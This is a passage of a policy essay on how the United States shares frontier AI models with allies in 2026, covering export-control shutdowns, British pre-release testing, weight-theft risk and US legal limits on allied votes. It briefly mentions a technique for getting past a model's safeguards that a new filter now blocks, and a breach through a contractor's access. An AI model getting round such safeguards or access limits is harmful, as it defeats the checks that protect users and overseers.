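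Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other members of Glasswing, including the foreign ones. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to do this, but it apparently did not want to act without the government's agreement.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models, lend staff to the government's testers, supply computing power for their research, and tell officials quickly about serious failures of its safeguards.

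An allied government would welcome any of these commitments, but Anthropic made them only to the United States. It hoped they might eventually serve as a model for international co-ordination. The dispute left the US government with more influence over a leading developer, while most foreign users only regained the access they had lost.

Allied access was an issue again at the NATO summit in Ankara in July. Fable was available by then, so the allies' main concerns were access to Mythos and the terms on which they would get later models.

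### What became of the trusted partners scheme

The Trump administration was already using the phrase "trusted partners" before Evian. The president's executive order of 2 June allowed developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who would also get it early. The allies were in effect asking to join an American programme that was still taking shape.

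The American programme then grew quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided who could try their most powerful models. By mid-July the administration was deciding, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that it approved companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for places in September without knowing how the government chose its partners.

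The allied version made much less visible progress. The talks at Evian were exploratory and ended without an agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks, but by December 2026 no country was publicly known to have become a trusted partner, and no public text set out members, conditions or a legal form.

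A private arrangement is possible because the administration has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

If allies joined the American programme, they would get only early access. That access would rest on an executive order, which the president can change without consulting other governments. A treaty could at least commit Washington to giving partners notice before cutting them off, or to letting them keep using a model for a fixed period.

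In November the United States signed a declaration on AI security with other members of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* counts nine partners, while EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* counts eight. The declaration creates five working groups to protect sensitive technologies and supply chains. These groups may give the partners a regular forum for consultation on what they should guard from China, but the declaration is not meant to share American models with them.

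### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the leading American companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. The institute gets deeper access than an ordinary customer and can report weaknesses to the developer in time to fix them. The testing also gives Britain early warning. Before Mythos and Fable came out, the government used what it had learned to advise companies and regulators on their defences.

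On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to some American organisations without giving it to AISI.

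The United States argued that its government should secure its own systems before a model went to partners. An official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". It is sensible to repair government networks before more people can use a tool that finds flaws in them. But AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, so if the policy already existed, it had not prevented the institute from testing those models.

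Testing second would not matter much if AISI still had time to do it before release. With Mythos 5.1, American organisations were using the model before the British had examined it. AISI could still have warned British companies about what the model could do, but it would have been too late to get a weakness fixed before launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), American developers could again share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble with the White House. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

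The reversal did not oblige any company to share its models. Before September, AISI needed only a developer's agreement. It now also depends on the White House, because the administration has shown it can stop the testing with a request, without a law or an order.

AISI also could not hold back a model it thought was dangerous. In the June debate, a member of the Lords asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch in Britain. The minister did not take up the idea and said existing regulators were best placed to judge the risks in their own sectors.

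### Why Washington changed course

The table sets out what the allies wanted in 2026 and what they got.

| What allies wanted | What they got | Who decided | Right involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exemption for Britain from the June order | No exemption, but Fable returned for everyone on 1 July | The Trump administration | Access |
| Trusted partner status | Talks, with no publicly known agreement by December | The Trump administration | Access |
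| Common standards for frontier models | A promise to share data and a planned meeting of ministers | The G7 leaders together | Consultation, on standards only |
| Early testing by AISI | Permission for developers to share models again | The White House, then each developer | Access |

Domestic considerations explain the June reversal better than allied pressure does. US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, and they did so after it built the new filter. They restored access to Mythos for American organisations first, and no ally received special treatment. The shutdown had also cut off American customers and created trouble for Anthropic just as it was preparing to go public. The allies' complaints to Lutnick at Evian may have sped up the reversal, but there is no sign that they changed its terms.

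The allies were also lucky that Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. Americans lost the models too, so American companies had their own reasons to want the order lifted. If a developer builds a reliable nationality check to avoid another total shutdown, a similar order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. Allied governments would then have to lobby Washington with much less help from American customers.

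Allied pressure is a more plausible explanation for the October reversal. American users had lost nothing when the White House asked companies to make AISI wait, so they had little reason to object. *Britain regains its status as a privileged US partner in AI* (Kunitsyna, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. This is weak evidence, because the article appeared on Vesti, a Russian state news site.

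The administration was also growing more willing to oversee AI companies at home. It had signed the White House Accord in late September, and on 9 October its task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Support for outside testing would have fitted this change even if Britain had not complained.

Both explanations may be right. In October, Britain also had AISI's findings to offer, which could help American officials and developers make their models safer at no cost to the United States, whereas in June it was asking only to use a product.

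## Security objections to foreign staff and allied governments

American officials gave security as their reason for both the June order and the September request about AISI, and the same argument applies to every proposal for allied participation. Each foreign official, researcher or data centre that joins an AGI project gives a hostile state another target. Allied security services differ in quality, and the attacker can pick the weakest. If a thief copies a model's weights, nobody can get them back. An ally may also elect a new government or move closer to China, and its scientists would keep the knowledge they had gained from the project.

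Allied personnel have passed secrets to adversaries before. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos with the British mission. In 2012 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, pleaded guilty to selling secrets to Russia, including intelligence from Canada's allies. But Theodore Hall, who also spied at Los Alamos, was American. An all-American project would also be at risk of espionage, so the strength of the objection depends on how much risk the allies would add and which parts of the project they would expose.

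### Four things that could leak

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft because anyone with enough chips could use them immediately. Stolen weights would matter less once a better model came out.

Training methods are the techniques that developers use to build a model or make it more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that a stolen method can be worth more than any single model because it can improve several generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A year of improvements therefore had almost the same effect as tripling the number of chips. To use a stolen method, a thief would still need chips, data and engineers, which China has but a criminal gang does not.

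Methods are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. One defence against the theft of weights is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the building. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days. A 20-page description of how the developers trained the model might take a tenth of a second, and a researcher could remember the main points without copying anything.

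Test results cover what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, so they would help an attacker until the developer fixed the weaknesses. Plans include the dates of training runs, the location of data centres and how the project would respond to a crisis. They go out of date quickly, but they could help a rival sabotage the project. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argues that the temptation to sabotage will grow as AI takes over more of AI research, because a country might then permanently lose its lead after even a short delay.

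An ally's role determines which of these it could leak.

| Role | Weights | Training methods | Test results | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | No | Only in outline | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher | Only if the job requires it | Yes | Often | In part |
| Data centre host | Yes, if the model runs there | Some, if training happens there | No | Only for its own site |
| Shareholder | No | No | Only what the company publishes | Only what the company tells investors |

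An ally with more power over the project does not always pose a greater security risk. An allied government could vote on a model's release, or even veto it, after seeing only the test results and the release plan. A country hosting a data centre might have no vote, but it would have the model's weights on its territory. On security grounds alone, the US government should be more willing to let Japan vote on a model's release than to give it a copy of the model.

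### How well companies protect weights now

The five-level RAND scale that Belfield uses comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes the kind of attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
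| 3 | Criminal syndicates, or a company's own staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. They have since improved a little. According to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, also puts the leading companies at about level 3, though it says Anthropic has adopted a few level 4 measures.

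The essay also describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached a restricted model through a contractor's access on the day the company announced the model. Anthropic lists security among the areas where it must "quickly and dramatically improve". Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers have also started hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

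Level 5 is years away. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would require developers to keep the most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, in shielded buildings where nobody could be alone with the machines. RAND doubts that developers could reach Level 5 without significant government help.

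### One site or nine

Suppose each site that holds the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year. With nine sites, one for each founding member of MacAskill's project, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹). Over five years, the chance would be about 10 per cent with one site and 60 per cent with nine.

The risk of a leak would depend on which hosts were chosen as well as how many, because some sites would be less secure than others. If one of the nine sites had a 10 per cent chance of a leak and the others 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 per cent. Closing the weakest site would reduce it to about 15 per cent.

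The sites would not be independent either. If they all used the same chips and software, one flaw could expose them all at once. If every site leaked in the same years, the yearly chance of at least one leak across the nine sites would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single site. If no two sites ever leaked in the same year, it would be 18 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is therefore close to the worst case, provided that 2 per cent is right for each site. Nobody knows the real figure for each site, and it would probably rise at whichever one attackers thought was the easiest target.

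The calculation also depends on how secure the American site is. If a hostile state had a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights there, adding eight allied sites at 2 per cent each would raise the total risk to about 40 per cent. If the chance at the American site were only 2 per cent, the same eight sites would raise the total to about 17 per cent. At today's level of security, a capable state hardly needs to steal the weights through an ally, so the objection to allied sites will become stronger as American security improves.

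### What excluding foreigners would cost

An American project that banned foreign staff would lose many of the people who build the models today. Thiergart says that an "extremely high proportion" of technical staff lack US citizenship, and that some may be irreplaceable in critical positions. She guesses from her informal dealings with the companies that about 70 per cent of xAI's technical staff are East Asian, but this is a poor measure of how many people a ban would exclude because many of them may be US citizens. She argues that China has a much larger talent pool, so the United States should welcome anyone who wants to help and can pass a suitable check.

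A ban could also cause the leaks it was meant to prevent. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could get secrets from former employees. Dismissing every foreign researcher would create a large number of former employees at once, many of them angry and looking for work abroad. The June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff, could have had this effect if it had lasted.

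Staff who are already in the country can leak secrets too. Thiergart mentions a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The engineer's case is a good reason to check staff and monitor what they download, but a weak reason to exclude British or Japanese officials. Zelikow and colleagues think a coalition is practically necessary to defend against AI threats, partly because AI companies' workforces and supply chains already cross borders.

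### Clearances and compartments

The Five Eyes arrangement partly addresses the security objection to foreign staff. Each government vets its own citizens, and the others normally accept the result, but the country that owns a secret still decides which partners may see it. Zelikow and colleagues value the alliance mainly as an example of how countries can build trust and work together against spies.

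Four of the founding countries in MacAskill's plan are outside Five Eyes, so they would have to rely on separate security agreements with Washington. The project could not easily exclude them, because it would need their chip industries.

Allied vetting could make some foreign staff less of a security risk than they are now. The SL5 draft has companies use a private version of the US government's background questionnaire, but they can check the answers only against sources open to a private firm. The draft acknowledges that this may not keep out a state's agents. A scientist seconded by the British government would already have been checked against official records. Speed is the main difficulty, since Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the AI industry.

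Clearances reduce the chance of letting in a spy, and compartments limit what a spy who gets in can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments in their plan to protect methods. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. By level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, travel is restricted, and some staff might have to live on site.

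These rules would protect methods well, but researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Thiergart thinks extreme separation would slow the companies down too much. Allies would also gain less from sending staff, because a Japanese scientist who saw only one part of the training process could not tell Tokyo much about the whole.

### Inspectors and visits

Allied overseers could test the model without holding its weights, much as AISI has done. They would send it questions and study its answers while it stayed on the developer's machines. Someone could still try to copy the model's abilities by training another model on a large number of its answers, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). But ordinary customers can do this too, so a few allied testers would add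 little to the risk.

The remaining danger is that the results themselves could leak. The project could reduce this risk by giving the most sensitive details to very few people and sending a wider group only a summary until the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

An inspector also needs to know that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. The SL5 draft calls for chips that can prove remotely which software they are running. If developers extended this proof to the weights, an ally could confirm that the model is the tested one without seeing the weights themselves. Allies could also send inspectors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, and it notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories.

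Under the SL5 draft, visitors without the highest clearance could enter the most secure areas if a cleared employee stayed with them throughout. A visit to a data centre would reveal little beyond its size and layout. A visit to a research office would be riskier, because the visitor could learn a valuable method from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Tiers on the F-35 model

Access could also depend on how much Washington trusts each ally. In the F-35 programme, Britain is the only partner in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands are in the second, and Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark are in the third. In 2009 the American programme office said that no partner, not even Britain, would receive the aircraft's software code.

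An AGI project could copy the F-35 program's tiers. Allies in the lowest tier might get access to finished models, those in the second tier might see test results and release plans, and those in the top tier might place researchers in a few compartments. None would get the weights. The F-35 tiers depend largely on payment, but an AGI project would need to base its tiers on security, so that a rich ally with a poor record of catching spies could not buy its way into a higher one.

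Tiers would also make it easier to demote an ally that changed sides. Washington could stop sending the ally new results, as it stopped Türkiye from receiving the F-35, but the ally's researchers would still know the training methods they had already learned.

### Hosting the weights

None of these measures is enough to secure an allied data centre that runs the newest model. Split keys would not protect a model while it is running, and the SL5 draft warns that the makers of today's chips do not promise protection against physical attack. A host government could seize the building and take as long as it liked to attack the chips.

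An ally could try to build its own level 5 site, but the SL5 draft requires each secure area that holds weights to be inside a single facility. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. If no one can, large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks, and training one model across several countries might be impossible. In that case, MacAskill's allied data centres could run finished models but might be unable to help train new ones.

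Strict security would also hinder the safeguards that allies want. Bostrom's kill switch relies on regular messages from several countries, and a data centre with no outside connections could not receive them over a network. Officials would have to deliver them by hand, or the designers would have to allow an exception that an attacker might exploit. It is also unclear whether a developer could serve the public from a level 5 site, so an ally that wanted the model for its hospitals might have to wait until the project agreed to run it under weaker protection.

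The US government has a good security case for keeping its newest model weights in the United States, and a weaker one for refusing to let allies see test results or vote on releases. The risk from allied researchers is harder to judge. Vetting and compartmentalized access would make them about as safe as American colleagues in the same jobs, but if their country changed sides, they could take home methods that stayed useful for years, whereas test results and plans would lose most of their value within months.

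## What American law and politics would allow

American law limits the rights that allies can be given, even where the security risk is small, as with test results. The president can consult allies and give them access to models without new legislation. Binding votes are much harder to grant, because the Constitution limits who may exercise the US government's powers. Any arrangement meant to outlast one president would also need support from Congress.

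### Access and staff

The Commerce Department runs the main export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a British engineer has exported it to Britain. The engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country the export counts as going to, and US permanent residents do not count as foreign.

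An AI company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign colleague only if the technology is controlled for that colleague's country. A Biden administration rule briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The company can therefore probably show its weights to a British colleague without a licence, unless the Commerce Department sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

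Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that it does. A user gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company could train its own model on a large number of answers. But giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

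Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the company's filters did not work.

The rule Commerce cited in its June letter was an especially poor fit for allies. It covers military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to the whole world. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to decide the case. Allies should not rely on the courts anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

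Congress could strengthen the government's position by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed the bill in January 2026. If it became law, an allied tester who only sent questions to a model could need a licence too.

Congress could also make sharing easier. In 2024 the United States lifted many defence export licence requirements for Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS submarine and technology pact, after finding that their export controls were comparable to its own. A similar exemption for AI would let vetted allied researchers work at American companies without a separate licence for each researcher. It would protect them from a sudden Commerce Department letter only if Congress also limited the department's power to send one.

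### Secrets and foreign owners

American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so most of what private AI companies know is not classified. Officials could classify most of the same kind of information in a state-run AGI project. Some test results are probably classified already, because the president's order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.

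The United States can share secrets with an allied government without a new law. Officials must decide that sharing serves American interests and that the ally will protect the information about as well as the United States does. The two governments usually sign a general security agreement first. Only US citizens can hold a full American clearance, so an allied official needs a clearance from their own government and can see only what American officials decide to release. For example, a Japanese overseer could lawfully read the results of a classified test only if the US government had chosen to share them with Japan.

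Companies with classified contracts must also follow rules on foreign ownership, control or influence. They have to report any foreign investor with 5 per cent or more of a class of shares. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- For a minority investor with no right to a board seat, the board may only need to resolve to keep the investor away from secrets.
- For one with a board seat but no control, the company and the government sign a security agreement.
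- A controlling investor may have to hand over its votes to American citizens approved by the government.

A separate government committee reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can examine even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. An allied pension fund with 2 per cent of Anthropic's ordinary shares should have little trouble under either set of rules, but an allied government that bought the same stake to influence the company would have much more trouble.

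### Votes on American decisions

If Congress created a federal board to license training runs and gave Germany one of the seats, Germany could not simply choose who filled it. The Supreme Court treats anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority under American law as an officer of the United States. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Even if the president nominated a German and the Senate agreed, that person would be an American officer rather than Germany's representative, and the president could probably dismiss the new member.

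Military uses raise a further problem, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. A treaty can ban a weapon outright, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A rule that American forces could use an AGI system only with the consent of five allies would be more constitutionally doubtful, because foreign governments would be making operational decisions during a war. Roosevelt made a similar promise to Churchill in 1943, but no court ever ruled on it.

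Allies might instead vote in an international body whose decisions the United States had promised to follow. A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide is the best guide to how American courts would treat such decisions. In the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, rich countries agreed to stop producing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members jointly accepted as critical. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 16 uses. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

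The Environmental Protection Agency then allowed the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the members' instructions to account for all available stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole American allowance.

The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the members' decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce. The judges reasoned that if they were, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or let other countries amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. The United States had agreed to those decisions, so an ally that had outvoted Washington could expect even less help from a court.

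The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and Judge Edwards, one of the three judges in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, called the holding "precise and limited". In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a lawyer who had served on the American delegation wrote that he had never heard anyone suggest the decisions lacked all legal force. The decisions might still bind the United States under international law, but the other members would have to enforce them by negotiating with Washington.

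MacAskill's plan would run into this problem over training limits. The project he proposes could change the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training models outside it. If the members voted to lower the limit to 10<sup>26</sup>, an American company could argue that no American law had changed and keep training above the new limit.

Congress might be able to draft an AGI statute that adopts future changes to the training limit. It did this for the Montreal Protocol by defining the treaty to include later "adjustments", a formal kind of change that needs no new ratification, and both sides in the case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. A company might still challenge the AGI statute as unconstitutional. Having an American agency issue each new limit as its own regulation would be safer, but the agency could refuse, so the allies would again be relying on Washington.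 Congress has also been wary of open-ended commitments to follow treaty changes. When it told the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out methyl bromide, it tied the schedule to the treaty as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade anything stricter.

### Treaty, statute or president's word

Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) distinguishes four ways the United States can make an international commitment, mainly by Congress's role in each. None of them guarantees funding, because only Congress can approve spending and it usually does so a year at a time.

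| Form | Who makes it | Money | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend) | Congress votes on it separately | Presidents have withdrawn alone, and Congress can override it with a later law |
| Statute-backed agreement | The president, with a majority in both houses | The statute can authorise spending, but Congress still has to provide the money | The president can often leave, but the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
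| Executive agreement | The president alone | Only what Congress has already approved | This president or the next can drop it |
| Non-binding statement | The president or other officials | Only what Congress has already approved | Either side can ignore it without breaking the law |

A treaty is the hardest kind of international agreement for the United States to make, but it is not much harder to leave than the other kinds. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him for acting without the Senate. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding who was right. Four justices thought courts should stay out of such a political dispute, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Later presidents left arms-control treaties with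 Russia in 2002 and 2019 without asking the Senate.

Backing an agreement with a statute does not guarantee that the United States will stay in it either. Congress authorised American membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, on condition that the country could leave with a year's notice. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

Congress has tried in one case to stop the president from withdrawing from a treaty alone. Since December 2023, a statute has barred the president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. An AGI agreement could include the same rule, but nobody has tested the rule. In 2020, the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even make the president wait before withdrawing from another treaty.

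Congress can also break an agreement itself. The American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States, though the country then breaches its obligation to the other members. Judges try to interpret the two as consistent if they can. Allies who lost access to the model this way would have a legitimate complaint, but it would not restore their access.

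The Senate can also attach conditions when it approves a treaty. It might require that no vote by the members of an AGI treaty apply to the American armed forces, and the president could not ratify the treaty without accepting that condition. Many treaties also need a statute before American courts can enforce them.

For most purposes, allies would do best with a statute. It needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, it can both change export rules and set up an agency, and it leaves some law in force if a president abandons the agreement. A president could make a deal faster alone, but it would be as fragile as the one Britain lost after 1945.

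### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

Congress has already set terms for sharing a dangerous technology with allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned such sharing, but later amendments replaced the ban with conditions that depend on what the United States shares.

For civilian nuclear power, section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement with each country. The partner must promise not to use American material for weapons, to keep it secure, and to get US consent before passing it on. In most cases the United States can demand the material back if the partner tests a nuclear device. The president must find that the agreement does not create an unreasonable risk, and then send it to Congress. An agreement that meets all the conditions takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto.

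Section 144 lets the president give an ally, or an alliance such as NATO, the secret information it needs to make defence plans, train staff and judge what an enemy can do. To receive weapon designs, an ally must still meet the "substantial progress" test that Britain met in 1958.

An AI version could attach conditions like these to each tier of access in a scheme modelled on the F-35 programme. Congress would see each agreement in advance, so its members could not complain, as they did in 1947, that a president had made promises without their knowledge.

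Some of the conditions would be much weaker for AI. Unlike uranium, a training method cannot be returned once a country's scientists have learned it, and the United States could not be sure that the country had deleted every copy of the weights. If Congress wants allies to stop training their own frontier models, it should not copy the "substantial progress" test, because those allies would never qualify.

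### Designs that look lawful

An advisory board is the simplest option. Allied officials could sit on it, read the test results and recommend a delay, because advice is not an exercise of American authority. Congress could strengthen the board by requiring the American regulator to wait 14 days for its opinion and explain in writing any decision to reject it. This right of consultation would have been useful in June 2026.

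The US government could also promise rights by contract, such as a minimum number of chips or 90 days' notice before it cut off access. If it broke the contract, American courts would usually award money rather than order it to restore access. The government can also escape liability if the breach results from a public measure that applies to everyone, such as an export rule. A contract between an ally and an AI company would be weaker still, because the company would have to obey such a rule.

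A separate international body offers the most room for real votes. The World Bank's foreign executive directors vote on its loans without being American officers, because the money belongs to the bank. Similarly, an AGI organisation that owned its chips, weights and contracts could let its members vote on how to use them. The American representative would take instructions from Washington and could be outvoted. A 1945 law lets the president protect such a body's property in the United States from search and confiscation, but the president can also withdraw that protection.

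This looks like the best legal basis for MacAskill's plan, but it works only for property that the organisation owns. If an American company kept the weights and licensed them to the organisation, the members could vote on how the organisation used its licence, but not on what the company did. An American export order could still stop the organisation from sending a model abroad from a data centre in Texas.

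### The June order and the licensing dispute

The president can already choose who gets early access to new models, at least when companies cooperate. Under his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The government gets access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners".

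This wording puts the US government first and every other partner second, so it gives some support to the September request that Britain's testers wait their turn, although the scheme is formally voluntary. The order neither excludes foreign partners nor mentions allies. Its intended users for defensive tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An ally that lost its place could not sue, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

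The order also states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Critics on both left and right think the administration has created a licensing system anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cites the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. Its author had predicted this outcome when the president signed the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration gave it the "green light" on 8 July. It argues that no company can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

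The administration denies that it approves releases, and no statute requires a developer to ask first. But the threat of an export letter gives developers a strong reason to ask, and the critics' account of how the system works in practice is more convincing.

Informal power of this kind could help allies in the short term. The president could tell companies to include Britain and Japan tomorrow, without asking Congress, and could reverse the decision the next day. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rule-making. Allies would be more secure under a published law, even if it gave them less.

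The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule them. Members of Congress have introduced two early bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A requirement to notify allies before a cut-off would fit naturally in such a law.

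### What Washington has said about sharing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He had already written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Before the meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported them, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg 2026).

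The speech is a bad sign for any plan in which foreign governments could outvote the United States, but it does not rule out sharing on American terms. The same administration kept the final decision when it joined with Japan in Genesis, signed declarations with the members of Pax Silica and, in October, let American companies resume early sharing with British testers. It also kept the final decision on access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to American organisations in September. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to "domestic and international partners", as Stan reported.

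Congress has paid more attention to the president's power over American companies than to allies. In June 2026 a group of House members led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft law called the Great American AI Act. Bracy also describes growing Republican criticism of Trump's light regulation, including a speech by Senator Josh Hawley against unrestrained AI development. But a senator who wants stricter rules for American companies such as OpenAI may not want Germany or other allies to help write them.

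Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings, demand the administration's secret framework and attach conditions to spending. They could at least get an answer to Conner's question about whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. But they cannot make an agreement with allies by themselves. Trump can veto a statute until his term ends in January 2029, and only the president can negotiate a treaty. The 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto or approve a treaty would have to include many Republicans.

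Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans whether they would share control of AGI, or its profits, with allies. In the nearest comparison, a 1949 poll, most Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. That poll is a poor guide to opinion on AI, which people can use at work and at home, but it shows that a close wartime alliance did not make voters willing to share a powerful technology. Answers today would probably depend on the question. Letting British experts help test American AI for safety would surely be more popular than letting Britain stop America from using it.

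### What American voters would give up and gain

Opponents of sharing can make a good case about money. Private investors now pay for frontier models, so a public project would be a new cost to American taxpayers. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would pay about $578 billion of a $1 trillion project for 52 per cent of the equity. That is $58 billion more than 52 per cent of the cost, because the United States would help pay for shares reserved for countries that stayed outside the project. The extra $58 billion comes to more than $400 for each American household, and many voters would ask why they should pay it to foreigners.

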